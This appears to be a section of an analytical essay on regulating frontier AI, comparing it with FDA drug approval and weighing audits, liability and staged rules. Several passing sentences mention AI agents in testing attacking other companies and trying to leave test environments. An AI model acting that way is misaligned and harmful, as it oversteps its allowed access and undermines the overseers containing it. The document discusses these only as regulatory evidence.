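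Approval works best when the product is clearly defined. A drug's molecule stays the same from the clinical trial to the pharmacy, but a customer can retrain an AI model slightly or connect it to new software, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. These changes also make evidence harder to combine. A regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same drug, but may learn little about any one copy of a model from incidents involving thousands of differently modified copies.

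Drug regulators know roughly what to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar side effect, and researchers have established ways to measure it and estimate its probability. Nobody can do this for the worst AI risks, some of which perhaps nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

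An AI model may also be dangerous before its developer asks for approval. A failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased model, and agents in testing have already attacked other companies. A regulator would therefore need to watch development as well as release, which would take a lot of staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their studies. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

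One incentive in the drug system may fit AI quite well. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies behave well in front of the regulator because they will soon need its approval for something else. Frontier developers release new models even more often than drug companies release new drugs. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, which suggests that a similar incentive can affect AI developers.

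AI regulation could also develop in stages, as drug regulation did. In 1906, Congress gave the government power to remove dangerous drugs from sale. It did not require review before sale until the 1930s, or proof that a drug works until 1962. Lighter rules and better science helped make the stricter rules possible. Registration and incident reports could help prepare for stricter AI rules by showing which dangers occur and which tests predict them.

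Drug regulators now often approve cancer drugs because they shrink tumors, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. AI regulators might look for a similar early sign, such as how often a model's agents try to leave a test environment. They would first need evidence that the sign predicts serious harm.

This approach works only if early mistakes are survivable. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, which may justify stricter rules from the start. Their objections are therefore stronger against copying the FDA's procedure now than against ever letting the government block a model.

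### The argument that AI law is already mature

Supporters of the current laws can point out that legislators acted before a catastrophe, which their predecessors often failed to do. According to Brundage and colleagues, the United States began requiring review of drugs before sale only after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it tightened aviation standards after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The three American frontier AI laws passed without a comparable disaster.

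These laws have also converged. The three states' laws and the FRONTIER Act share a computing threshold and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. Like them, the EU's code relies on safety frameworks, outside evaluation and incident reports. An auditor who learns to assess one framework can therefore assess others.

The rules also have some force. Illinois has made yearly audits law, and the European Commission can inspect models and impose large fines. Courts have let families and state governments sue without waiting for new statutes, so victims don't depend on a single regulator being able and willing to act. Drug law took 56 years after the 1906 act to require proof of effectiveness, while the Illinois audit requirement became law 29 months after Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Few safety regimes had much of an enforcement record that early.

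### What remains untested

Agreement on definitions is only limited progress, because the definitions can share the same mistake. The American laws all use the same computing threshold, which is becoming outdated. The laws also agree on a rather narrow set of harms. Brundage and colleagues compared what different rules cover and found that the California and New York laws cover information security fully and deliberate misuse partly, but omit emotional dependence on AI and its role in self-harm, which are central to many of the chatbot lawsuits. The EU's code partly covers these.

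Until the first Illinois audits in 2028, no one can know whether auditors will find serious problems or approve everything. Congress could also override the audit requirement before then. Even if that is now less likely, a developer that expects federal law to change has less reason to prepare for a state audit.

The right to sue does not reliably lead to compensation. Courts have not settled the main questions about chatbots and hacks, and even a family with a strong claim may find that the company is bankrupt, as Character Technologies is. Enforcement is also untested, with no known penalties under the American frontier laws or their EU counterpart.

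Fast legislation shows that lawmakers are acting, but not that the system works. Under the WHO's approach, a regulator earns a high grade by inspecting, testing and acting on what it finds, and AI regulators outside China have barely started doing this.

### Is maturity the wrong aim?

Some people would not want AI regulation to mature quickly, because early rules could make bad standards permanent. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had required developers to test the final version of each model just before release, as was common then. Auditors would have trained staff and sold services based on that test, and developers would have had a legal reason to concentrate on it. Two years later, the most revealing accident involved an internal model during testing. Brundage and colleagues strongly support auditing, but they warn that standardization could lock in immature practices. They want auditors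 to be free to choose their own methods and follow up unexpected problems.

Early standards are risky because too little is known about which tests work. This is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of statutes, but most of what makes a regime mature does not depend on choosing the right test. An accident board can investigate whatever goes wrong, and victims need compensation whichever test the developer ran. Investigations would also supply evidence for better standards, so postponing them would delay learning which tests work.

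The objection is stronger against inspections, because an inspector needs a standard to apply. A regulator could reduce the danger by letting each required test expire after two years unless new evidence showed that the test was useful. Some bad tests would still survive, but their supporters would have to defend them regularly.

Waiting can also entrench bad standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that early habits of access and disclosure influence what later laws can realistically demand. Anthropic and OpenAI are forming those habits now by negotiating contracts with evaluators they chose. If developers routinely redact the most informative evidence until 2028, they can tell the first Illinois auditors that this is normal practice.
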